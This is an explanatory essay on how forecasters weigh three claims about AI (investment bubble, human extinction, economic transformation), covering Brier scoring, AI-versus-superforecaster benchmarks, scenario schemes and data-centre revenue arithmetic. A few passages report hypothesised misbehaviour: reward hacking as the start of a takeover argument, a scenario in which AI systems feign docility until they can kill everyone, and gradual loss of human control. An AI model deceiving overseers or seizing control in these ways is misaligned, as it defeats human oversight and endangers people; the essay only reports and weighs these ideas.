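# Bubble, extinction or transformation: how forecasters weigh three expectations about AI

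## The three expectations and the people who forecast them

Three expectations dominate discussion of the future of artificial intelligence (AI): that it is an investment bubble, that it could cause human extinction, and that it will transform work and daily life. Researchers, professional forecasters and gamblers have put probabilities on all three. Their estimates vary widely, partly because people use the same words to mean different things.

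A bubble exists when asset prices or investment are well above what future profits can justify. *The Wire* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's daily log of AI news, reports that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, raised more than $93 billion in November 2026 by selling shares at $83 each. People who expect a bubble think profits large enough to justify such prices will come too late or not at all. One of the forecasts that *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) follows is whether the Nasdaq, the American share index heavy with technology companies, will fall at least 65% from its peak before the end of 2030. A crash that severe would be consistent with a bubble but wouldn't prove one, since prices can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI profits.

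The extinction claim is that AI could kill all humans or, as some surveys word it, nearly all. Some forecasts cover the wider category of existential catastrophe, which also includes humanity permanently losing control over its future. In November 2026 a board member of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, warned that an AI takeover of society could be months away. *The Wire* summarises the argument as starting with reward hacking, in which an AI system earns high marks in training without doing what its trainers wanted, and ending with the possible extinction of humanity.

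Transformation means a change in work, output and daily life at least as large as the one electricity brought. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how it might begin. If AI keeps getting better at prediction, finance changes first, and human stock analysts "go the way of horse-drawn carriages and kerosene lamps". Transformation would extend such change from one profession to the whole economy.

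AI has advanced quickly. By December 2026 the leading systems are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge collections of text and can write, reason and operate a computer. More than a billion people use AI. In November a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof came out of work with Claude, and computers have checked every step. LLMs are also used for more routine research. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates that an LLM can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic to answer one question. But AI forecasters cannot open some web pages that people can read easily, and their reasoning is sometimes overconfident.

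### How a probability forecast is made and scored

A probability forecast begins with a question precise enough to settle later, using written rules called resolution criteria. When a group of philanthropists started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, Astral Codex Ten asked an AI system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the US rate of these infections would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%.

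Part of its reasoning came from a base rate, or how often an outcome followed in similar past cases: fifty years of work on cold vaccines had produced none. The rest considered several conditions that would all have to be met. The project's own timetable left little room before 2040, people might not bother with a regular nasal spray for a mild illness, and the United States does not routinely count colds, so even if they were halved, that might be hard to verify. Requiring several conditions lowers the probability quickly. For example, four independent conditions with an even chance each have about a 6% chance of all being met. Preseen's system gave 8.8% to the same question, and a human forecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the wording. The three forecasts are similar but could all be wrong, and nobody will know until 2040.

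The forecasting platform Metaculus has its own AI forecasters start by reading the question, the resolution criteria and a summary of the news. They then write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes, and finally a probability. Metaculus also tells them to give extra weight to the status quo, because the world changes slowly most of the time. This is sensible advice for ordinary questions, since 67% of the yes-or-no questions in a spring 2026 Metaculus tournament resolved No. But it also lowers the probability they give to any sharp break with the past, such as extinction or transformation.

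The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Take a forecast of 70%:

- if the event happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09;
- if it does not, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25. A 70% forecast scores better than that if the event happens and much worse if it does not.

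Because the error is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that an event has a 70% chance. Stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. Stating 90% to sound more decisive gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as stating 50%.

A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because unlikely things sometimes happen. Many questions are needed to check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being skilled. A person who answered 33% to every yes-or-no question in that Metaculus tournament would have been almost perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.22,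 but their forecasts would not have helped anyone tell which events were more likely. Good forecasters are calibrated and also give probabilities far from the average rate when the evidence supports it.

### Who makes the forecasts

Domain experts are people, such as AI scientists, economists and policy researchers, whom survey organisers choose for their knowledge. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting checkable predictions from political and economic experts and waiting to see which came true. He published the results in 2005. According to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the specialists did barely better than random guessing. Incentives may be part of the problem. An expert's standing depends on publications and persuasive explanations, and a wrong answer in a survey about 2040 does it almost no harm.

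Tetlock went on to find people who were good at forecasting. A superforecaster is someone selected for top accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, whatever their profession. Many now forecast for a living. Good Judgment, a company that sells their forecasts to governments and businesses, has a commercial reason both to keep the forecasts accurate and to defend their reputation. Metaculus picks a similar group, its Pro Forecasters, for their record on the platform and for explaining their reasoning clearly.

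Surveys include members of the public as a point of comparison. They are not selected for skill and have little reason to spend long on a question. They appear alongside experts and superforecasters in LEAP, a recurring survey run since 2025 by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock.

Participants in prediction markets select themselves. They buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. Kalshi and Polymarket are the best-known markets. Traders have the strongest incentive on this list to be right, because they profit from it, but their profit depends on the resolution criteria. Astral Codex Ten describes traders who exploit wording that departs from the common-sense meaning of a question, and a few who threatened journalists over reporting that would have lost them money.

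Scenario writers describe in detail one or more ways the future could go, often year by year. They select themselves for the role, and readers decide whom to take seriously. A vivid scenario attracts attention long before anyone can check it, so writers have little incentive to be accurate unless they commit to dates and probabilities. Others can sometimes score the scenarios for them. Preseen, for example, has a public question on which plan from a report called *AI 2040* will come closest to what happens. Harford thinks scenario exercises are also useful for making experts and decision makers think through possibilities together.

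The newest forecasters are AI systems. Most consist of a commercial LLM inside a "scaffold", a program that leads it through searching, reading, estimating and combining several estimates. Tournaments show which systems forecast well, and their makers can earn money from good forecasts. Metaculus offered outside developers $50,000 in prizes in its spring 2026 tournament, and one founder told Astral Codex Ten that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Stories like that come from winners, so they are weaker evidence than a contest whose organisers publish every entrant's score.

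### How good AI forecasters are in late 2026

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest of around fifty questions on current events, open to people and AI systems. In spring 2026, humans took the top two places and Preseen's system came third. Forecasters on Metaculus then gave a 15% chance that an AI would win the summer Cup. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported in September that an AI had won for the first time. The 15% forecast earns a poor Brier score of 0.72, although events given a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven. With so few questions, luck also has a considerable effect on the ranking. De Neufville, who had written a year earlier that LLMs could not compete with the best humans and has since changed his mind, compares Cup results to exhibition matches. The stakes are also small, with a prize pool of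 $5,000 for the autumn Cup, which runs until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

FutureEval, also from Metaculus, is a stricter test. It compares a team of ten Pros with the ten best AI systems, or bots, on the same questions at nearly the same time. In the spring round, Metaculus gave the Pros three days for each of 99 questions and let them read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half without seeing the Pros' forecasts or discussion. The organisers chose the bot team using a separate set of questions, so that bots could not get onto the team through luck on the shared ones.

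The head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome divided by the Pro team's. A negative score means the Pros are ahead. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored −20.03, roughly as if the Pros had given the true outcome 70% and the bots 57%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports scores of −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer, the latter roughly equivalent to 70.2% for the Pros and 70% for the bots. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten, so the summer result is a tie, though a noisy one. Ranked as individuals, four of the ten Pros still finished above every bot. Adding more bots to the team did not help either, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

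ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of the comparison uses "dataset questions", which a program generates from series such as share prices, and half uses "market questions", which come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading one, from the company Cassi AI, had also scored slightly above the superforecasters' median on market questions, a first for any AI system. By October, Harford reports, superforecasters scored 68.9 on the benchmark's index, the best specialised systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and LLMs without special tuning just over 61. All of these scores are closer to 50, which a forecaster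 would get by giving every outcome a 50% chance, than to a perfect 100.

Good Judgment disputes the comparison. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and have not taken part since, so today's systems answer different questions, and comparing the two requires a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that these people worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise as news arrives. It also raises the possibility that AI systems copy market prices instead of adding their own judgment. In earlier results, the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

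Good Judgment sells the product being compared, but the Forecasting Research Institute itself concedes that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. In a LEAP survey from February 2026, the superforecasters' median forecast was that AI would beat the benchmark by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many of these superforecasters had already said such a win would mean little.

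FutureEval avoids ForecastBench's main weakness because its human forecasts are current, and its forecasters work together and answer the same questions as the machines. Good Judgment cited the Pros' large lead on FutureEval as evidence for its side. That lead lasted through mid-2025 but had nearly disappeared by spring 2026. The case for rough parity between humans and machines on short-range questions therefore does not depend on ForecastBench.

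Forecasts on long-range questions are harder to judge because almost none of those questions have resolved. When Astral Codex Ten asked about a US–China treaty to slow AI, with verification of data centres, FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that tests by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year ago found AI systems significantly worse at questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?", and that the experts he spoke to still put them behind the top superforecasters. AI progress has also surprised both human and AI forecasters. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters of both kinds gave a 5% chance that by the end of the year AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics that includes the Riemann hypothesis.

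## Which of the three can be true together

The three expectations concern different things, so if one is true, the others could still be true or false, though they may become more or less likely. The bubble claim is about prices and profits, and someone with perfect foresight could settle it by comparing what investors paid with what they later earned. Transformation is about how much work, output and daily life change, regardless of who profits. Extinction is about whether people survive.

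The three claims also differ in strength. People who call AI a bubble usually mean that prices are too high now, while those who warn of extinction mostly mean that it could happen. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance takes the risk seriously but still expects humanity to survive.

The bubble and transformation claims also come in degrees. Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it*, compares asking whether AI is overvalued to asking the same about the internet in 1996, when some parts were wildly overvalued and others undervalued. Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual economic growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). A yes-or-no answer about transformation therefore needs a threshold, such as a change as large as the one electricity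 brought.

### The eight combinations

Three yes-or-no claims make eight combinations, but the definitions, read literally, rule out three of them. Extinction would change daily life more than electricity did, so it would count as transformation. It would also end all profits, so every share bought shortly beforehand would have been overpriced, making it a bubble too. Extinction could then occur only together with both of the others, and the wording of the definitions would settle a question people actually disagree about.

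The terms are more useful if "transformation" covers only change that people live through, and if AI counts as a bubble only when prices would be too high even if humanity survived. Investors already seem to reason this way. Edward Chancellor, a historian of bubbles who wrote half of Grantham's *Valuing AI* (2026), repeats the market saying "always sell asteroid insurance", because nobody will be left to collect if an asteroid hits. With these definitions, all eight combinations are coherent, and most have defenders.

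In *AI’s ‘existential risks’ are all hype*, McNamee (2026) argues that AI is a dangerous financial bubble and that rogue technology will not kill us. A former investor in Google and Facebook, he points to the apparent lack of business customers who pay more for AI than it costs to provide. But he also believes AI "may one day be transformative". In *AI doomerism is misplaced* (Farah, 2026), the writer Cory Doctorow makes the same two claims about the bubble and extinction.

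Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer, was among the first to call AI a bubble (Bateman and Zitron, 2025, *AI’s Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*). He also doubts the transformation, calling generative AI's impact on the global economy dubious (Zitron, 2026, *AI Had Better Work Out*).

Other people who expect a crash think the technology will outlast it. Ruchir Sharma, the chairman of Rockefeller International, made this case in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026. According to Huxiu's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* ("Who will burst the AI bubble?", 2026), Sharma expects a shake-out among some 70,000 AI start-ups. The few survivors would carry the technology forward, but the productivity gains could take decades to appear. Cahn, an early-stage AI investor, thinks the transformation has already begun, even though spending on data centres and chips has reached unsustainable levels. In *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (2026),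 he gives the examples of AI designing chips and circuit boards and doing PhD-level battery research.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, combines transformation with extinction risk. Its scenario *AI 2027* (2025) describes AI systems taking over AI research and improving very quickly. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) cites the scenario's "race" version among its sources for the view that human life would not survive an uncontrolled superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. Grantham, an investor who has long warned of bubbles, takes all three claims seriously. He expects AI shares to collapse, thinks AI may matter as much as the railways did, and found a recent book predicting extinction "chilling and very persuasive".

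In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect transformation to be slow. Wynne and Derr expect less change. In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, they think AI might plausibly add 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade.

The table sorts these people by which claims they consider true or, for extinction, a serious risk. Several take no position on share prices, so their placement in the bubble column is approximate. The probabilities in the last column are invented for a worked example.

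| Bubble | Transformation | Extinction | Assessment and nearest holders | Invented probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Possible, if modest change still brings large profits; Wynne and Derr | 8% |
| Yes | No | No | Plausible; Zitron | 20% |
| No | Yes | No | Plausible; Narayanan and Kapoor, for slow change | 27% |
| Yes | Yes | No | Plausible; McNamee, Sharma, Cahn | 35% |
| No | No | Yes | Unlikely; no obvious defender | 1% |
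| Yes | No | Yes | Unlikely; no obvious defender | 1% |
| No | Yes | Yes | Defended as a risk; AI Futures Project | 4% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Defended as a risk; Grantham | 4% |

The invented probabilities add up to 100% because exactly one row will turn out to be true. To find the probability of a single claim, a forecaster adds up the rows in which it holds:

- bubble: 20 + 35 + 1 + 4 = 60%;
- transformation: 27 + 35 + 4 + 4 = 70%;
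- extinction: 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10%.

These three probabilities add up to 140%, which is possible because the claims overlap. Anyone who gives 60% to a bubble and 70% to transformation must give at least 60 + 70 − 100 = 30% to both happening. In this example the overlap is 35 + 4 = 39%.

The rows also determine how much a forecaster should revise the other two probabilities after learning about one claim. If this forecaster became certain that AI was a bubble, the four rows without a bubble would be ruled out. The probability of transformation would fall from 70% to 39/60, or 65%, and that of extinction from 10% to 5/60, or about 8%. Somebody who thought the claims were more closely linked would revise their probabilities more. But a fall in AI shares, like the one in late 2026, cannot by itself refute a forecast of transformation.

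### How one claim affects another

A technology can succeed while its investors lose money, because much of the benefit can go to its customers. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million but earns its owners only $60 million over its life, because competition has forced prices down. The owners lose $40 million, but their customers get computing worth $200 million more to them than they pay for it. Soft Machines' *The economic impact of AI*, a blog post that sketches three scenarios, describes how this could happen to AI. Competition from rival models, many of them open source, would destroy the big companies' power to set prices, and the infrastructure would pay off only for later owners.

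Bad timing can have the same result. During the British railway mania of 1836–37, Chancellor writes, a press report called the opponents of railways madmen. Railway shares fell by half soon afterwards, although the report was right about railways in the long run. Slow transformation is therefore compatible with a bubble and even makes one more likely, since investors who paid for profits in five years may have to wait thirty.

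Zitron (2026) argues in *Bursting Bubbles* against taking comfort from such cases, because bubbles are always destructive and really benefit only the wealthiest. That is a good reason not to welcome a bubble, but it has no bearing on whether transformation follows one.

Extinction would require very capable AI, but not an economic boom beforehand. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, distinguish three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Companies then build it into widely used products, and finally it has measurable effects on society. With electricity, two to four decades passed between first adoption and productivity gains across US manufacturing, but a dangerous AI capability can do harm at the first stage.

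*Five Worlds of AI*, a 2023 essay by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, describes an extreme version called Paperclipalypse. In it, AI systems pretend to be docile tools until they are able to kill everyone, and they improve themselves so quickly that people might not notice. There might not be a smaller disaster first to raise the alarm, and the economy could look quite ordinary up to the last day.

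Other routes to extinction require transformation first. Amadori and colleagues describe one in which companies, governments and armies hand over more and more decisions to AI until people can no longer take them back. That could only happen after AI had spread through most of the economy. AI capable of defeating humanity would also be very valuable to businesses, so its makers would have a strong reason to sell it widely. Extinction without transformation therefore seems unlikely, although it would be more likely if capabilities advanced within months while businesses took decades to adapt.

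A crash could delay both transformation and extinction, because training more capable AI takes expensive computing. According to Stringham, 52% of fund managers in a Bank of America survey in November 2026 thought that at least one of the biggest builders of AI infrastructure would announce lower spending within six months. Start-ups would be especially exposed to a crash. Cahn points out that software companies survived the 2022 downturn by cutting staff, but most AI companies employ few people and spend almost everything on chips, so in a crash these companies would have to raise money at much lower valuations or go bankrupt.

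The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, imagines such a slump in Plateau, one of five scenarios in *The future of AI*. Investors stop funding AI companies, which can no longer train ever-larger models. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI shares then fall sharply, yet coding assistants and research tools go on attracting tens of millions of users each. The scenario is weak evidence about the effect of a crash, though, because its models also reach technical limits, and a lack of money alone might have slowed them much less. Real models did not level off in 2026 as the scenario's did. Data centres would also keep running after a crash, and new owners could buy them cheaply, so any delay might be short.

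The expectation of transformation also attracts investment, which pays for the capabilities that would bring transformation about. Sarma and colleagues warn that the companies spending the most on AI often make the boldest forecasts, so their spending does not independently confirm those forecasts. Companies may also spend heavily because they fear falling behind a rival.

### Published ways of dividing the future

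Several authors have sorted AI's possible futures into a few types, but none of the best-known schemes has room for all three claims. Aaronson and Barak sort their five worlds by whether AI runs out of steam, whether civilisation recognisably continues, and whether the result is good or bad:

- in AI-Fizzle, AI disappoints, much as nuclear power did;
- in Futurama, it brings a revolution like the industrial one, mostly for the better;
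- in AI-Dystopia, a revolution of the same size brings surveillance, job losses and inequality;
- in Singularia, superhuman AI creates a utopia;
- in Paperclipalypse, it wipes out humanity.

The five-worlds scheme came without probabilities and allowed that the future might be a mixture. Metaculus later turned the worlds into a question with one correct answer, to be settled in 2050. In *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), forecasters gave 29.9% to Futurama, 26.3% to AI-Dystopia and 18.3% to Singularia, which left about 25% for AI-Fizzle and Paperclipalypse together. The scheme doesn't cover financial outcomes. Investors could lose their money in any of the five worlds, including Futurama, where the technology flourishes.

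Amadori and colleagues, who work at the campaign group ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture, sort expert beliefs about AI into three doctrines. The "dominance doctrine" holds that whoever first builds superintelligence will be able to overpower everyone else. The "extinction doctrine" holds that humanity will lose control of superintelligence, and it covers permanent loss of power as well as death. The "replacement doctrine" holds that AI will take over many human tasks without ending the economic and political order.

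The paper's scheme doesn't include a bubble, and its replacement doctrine covers a wide range, from partial automation to humans taking part in the economy only as owners and consumers. Replacement would include both an ordinary productivity gain and a transformation larger than electricity. The doctrines also fit some people badly. The paper classifies essays by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as replacement, though both have also signed a warning about extinction.

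Sarma and colleagues sort forecasters by how they think AI will progress, with artificial general intelligence (AGI) defined as AI able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. "Scaling maximalists" expect more computing power to produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think AGI will require new methods and usually expect it later. "Economic skeptics" may agree with either camp about the technology but expect the economy to change slowly, perhaps from the 2040s. This is the clearest of the schemes on timing and the only one that separates what AI can do from how it affects the economy. But it does not separate scaling maximalists who expect utopia from those who expect extinction, or people who would buy AI shares at current prices from those who would not.

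The Dallas Fed's 2025 chart shows four possible paths for US output per person, which has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1870. One line continues that trend to 2050, and another adds the 0.3 percentage points a year for a decade, which would leave output about 3% higher than otherwise. In the other two, AI surpasses human intelligence, and output either rises almost vertically or falls to zero, a path labeled "extinction". Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* reported that the chart was circulating among investors and policymakers.

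Richey complained in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug* that neither extreme line came from a model, a regression or even a spreadsheet. This is true, but Wynne and Derr had called both lines hypothetical and said there was little empirical evidence for either.

The larger problem with the Dallas graph is that it shows nothing between 3% more output and infinite output, where most forecasts of transformation would fall. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic's institute, fill some of this gap with scenarios for 2030. In their modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In their extreme case, the economy grows by 15% a year. A bubble would hardly show on the graph either way, since even the Great Depression did not shift the long-run trend.

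Soft Machines includes a bubble, an "intelligence explosion" and a quieter future in which AI does for prose what spreadsheets did for arithmetic. It omits extinction. In its crash the technology also disappoints, so it does not include Sharma's combination of a crash followed by transformation.

### Is talk of extinction marketing?

McNamee also charges that AI companies talked about existential risk to make AI seem inevitable and to avoid accountability for its harms. Some evidence supports this. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful, and talk of distant dangers can draw attention away from present ones.

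The theory does not explain the warnings from people outside the companies. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, also signed, and Amadori and colleagues note that Hinton had resigned from Google to speak freely about the risks. Grantham expects AI shares to fall, so he has no reason to promote them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book that impressed Grantham, wants governments to shut down advanced AI development, which would leave the companies with little to sell. McNamee himself writes that investors and officials embraced AI "despite" the companies' warnings, which suggests that the warnings did not work as advertising.

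Company leaders do not always talk up their own industry. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI board chair doubles down on CEO Sam Altman’s belief* that Altman and OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, both said AI was in a bubble.

The risk of extinction could be real even if a company warned of it for purely commercial reasons. Motive affects how much weight a speaker's word deserves. If a chief executive would warn of extinction whether or not the danger existed, the warning should neither raise nor lower a listener's estimate of the risk. People can examine the premises of the argument itself, that developers may build superintelligence before they know how to control it, without trusting any executive. The same applies to critics of AI. Zitron sells subscriptions to a newsletter about the AI bubble, but whether there is a bubble depends on prices and profits.

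## The argument that AI is an investment bubble

An asset is worth the money it will bring its owner, with later money counting for less. Investors adjust for the wait with a discount rate, the yearly return they could expect elsewhere for a similar risk. At a discount rate of 10%, $110 due in a year is worth $100 today. AI is a bubble if its eventual profits, discounted this way, are worth far less than investors paid for them.

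Investors can judge the odds correctly and still overpay in hindsight. Suppose a start-up has an even chance of ending up worth $200 a share or nothing. Ignoring interest, $100 is a fair price, but shareholders who paid it will have overpaid if the start-up fails.

Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics for research on asset prices, uses a stricter definition. In his Nobel lecture, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing*, he defines a bubble as an irrational rise in prices that implies a predictable large fall. He knows of no reliable evidence that anyone can predict such falls. If investors could, they would sell early and bring prices down at once. On this view, people identify bubbles only afterwards, when they remember the critics who happened to be right.

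Fama's objection is hard to answer for anyone who claims to know when prices will fall. In *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*, the Stanford economists Bernstein and Cummings (2026) repeated a bubble warning they had first given in October 2025. AI shares rose by more than 25% between the two warnings, and the market peaked eleven days after the second. The objection is weaker against the claim that profits will probably disappoint eventually, because betting against an overpriced share is expensive and a sceptic can run out of money before the price falls.

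People use "bubble" for three problems that can occur separately. Shares can cost too much even when the company does well. Cisco, whose equipment ran the early internet, went on to earn large profits, but its shares did not regain their March 2000 price until December 2025. Companies can also build more data centres than customers will pay to use. And borrowers can take on debt that they can repay only if they keep finding new lenders or investors.

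The usual argument that AI is a bubble has four premises. Companies are spending an enormous amount, the spending needs a certain level of revenue to pay off, revenue will fall short of it, and the way companies raised the money will spread the losses. The first three premises concern overbuilding and the last concerns debt. Judging whether shares are too expensive requires a separate calculation.

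### How much companies are spending

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta plan a combined $730–760 billion of capital spending in 2026 on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, according to the asset manager Janus Henderson. Axios' *AI's $1 trillion risk keeps growing* (2026) reports that the biggest technology companies are spending about twice as much on AI as in 2025, and that the total could pass $1 trillion in 2027.

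Peck (2026), in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, reports an estimate presented at the Brookings Institution that spending on the AI buildout will total $10.3 trillion by 2032. That would be 3.6% of US economic output a year, a larger share than railways, highways, the electricity grid or telecoms took during their booms.

Much of that money has only been forecast, and companies can cancel plans. The forecasts are also weak evidence of demand. In a Goldman Sachs model, for example, AI capital spending rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion a year. Goldman starts from Wall Street's estimates of future sales at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and calculates how many buildings and how much power those chips would require. The model doesn't include a forecast of whether customers will want the result. The amount already spent is smaller but still very large.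 Bernstein and Cummings estimate that six companies have invested about $1.2 trillion in AI since 2024.

### How much revenue the spending needs

A simple example shows how analysts get from spending to revenue. Suppose companies spend $800 billion in one year on equipment that lasts five years, and want a 10% annual return. The calculation is the same as for a repayment mortgage. The equipment has to bring in, every year for five years,

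800 × 0.10 / (1 − 1.10⁻⁵) ≈ $211 billion.

The companies must have $211 billion a year left after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs. If those costs take 40 cents of every dollar of sales, leaving a margin of 60%, the companies need 211 / 0.6, or about $352 billion of revenue a year. They spend another $800 billion each following year, so after five years they have five rounds of equipment in use and need about $1.8 trillion of revenue a year to cover them all.

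The answer depends heavily on how long the equipment earns money, so the table repeats the calculation for other lifetimes. Its last column covers $4 trillion of equipment in use, the amount five rounds would buy.

| Useful life | Yearly payment on $800 billion | Revenue needed at a 60% margin | Revenue needed for $4 trillion of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $322 billion | $536 billion | $2.7 trillion |
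| 5 years | $211 billion | $352 billion | $1.8 trillion |
| 6 years | $184 billion | $306 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| 8 years | $150 billion | $250 billion | $1.2 trillion |

Cutting the lifetime from five years to three adds $184 billion to the annual revenue each round needs. Raising the required return from 10% to 12%, as investors might when interest rates rise, adds only $18 billion.

Technology companies generally expect their chips to earn money for five or six years, according to Bernstein and Cummings. Older chips may still work after that, but newer ones do the same job with less electricity, so the rent from an older chip may not cover its power bill. Scarcity helps older chips stay profitable for longer. Anthropic says it pays significantly more for computing on short contracts than on long ones, which suggests that owners of spare chips can easily find customers. Buildings and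 power connections last longer than chips. If 40% of the $800 billion went to assets that last twenty years, the revenue needed would fall from $352 billion to about $274 billion.

Bernstein and Cummings make a fuller calculation for the six "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest data centres: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. These companies are due to spend $5.7 trillion from 2026 to 2030. They would need $13.1 trillion of AI revenue over ten years to break even, and $18.7 trillion to match the return on their existing businesses. The lower figure is roughly the six companies' total revenue over the past ten years, including cloud storage, online shopping and advertising.

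Callum Williams of *The Economist*, who had published his own analysis in July, collected several such estimates. Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*, report that they all put the requirement at $2.4–3.0 trillion a year by 2030. The simple formula gives a similar figure of about $2.5 trillion a year for $5.7 trillion of equipment lasting five years.

Other estimates put the required revenue at about four times capital spending, compared with 2.2 times in the worked example. In September 2025 the consultancy Bain expected the industry to need $2 trillion of new annual revenue by 2030 to support $500 billion of yearly capital spending. A year later Udinmwen (2026), in *AI spending is racing toward $1.5T a year*, reported that it would need $6 trillion by 2031.

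The estimates agree partly because they start from similar spending plans, and they depend on companies carrying out those plans. If customers spend less than expected, companies will probably build less and therefore need less revenue. That would limit future losses but would not help recover the $1.2 trillion already spent.

### Whether revenue will arrive in time

Even current AI revenue is uncertain. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* finds a 40-fold range in figures published for 2025, from $37 billion for American companies' spending on generative AI to $1.478 trillion for all AI spending worldwide. S&P Global (2026) expects "AI-exposed" revenue at 58 companies to reach $1.354 trillion by the end of 2026. Totals this broad can count the same money more than once, because the money a data centre owner spends on chips is also a chipmaker's revenue.

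Bernstein and Cummings count only the hyperscalers' extra revenue from AI, a total of $277 billion since 2024. To stay on course, the hyperscalers would have to earn $520 billion to $850 billion in extra AI revenue in the next year, three to four and a half times this year's figure. But under the most generous definition of AI revenue, the industry already earns a fifth or a sixth of what it needs by 2030.

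*The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) reports a forecast from the research company Gartner that data centres will need $8.5 trillion of revenue in total by 2030 and receive at most $3.6 trillion. Cummings told Peck that he expects AI to produce trillions of dollars of profits eventually, but too late to justify the investments. Factories also waited decades for the gains from electricity.

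Competition could also keep revenue down. The economist Baker (2026) argues in *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble* that AI is too cheap to support trillion-dollar companies. Chinese companies publish "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, and he thinks these are good enough for nearly everything people want. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. According to figures Baker got from Google's Gemini chatbot, leading American models cost $10–40 per million output tokens, while the top Chinese ones cost between $0.28 and $6.

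OpenAI and Anthropic also sell cheap models, at 50 cents per million tokens. Baker calculates that to earn $500 billion a year at that price, they would have to sell a billion billion tokens, enough for 75 trillion twenty-page papers. That is about 25 papers a day for every person on Earth.

The comparison with papers makes demand look more limited than it is. An AI agent that writes software also reads files, tries things out and checks its work, so it may use many thousands of tokens for each page a person sees. Anthropic's accounts also cast doubt on Baker's claim that almost no one has a use for the expensive models. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports sales of $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. Most of that revenue came from customers who paid by the token and could have used Chinese models for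 much less.

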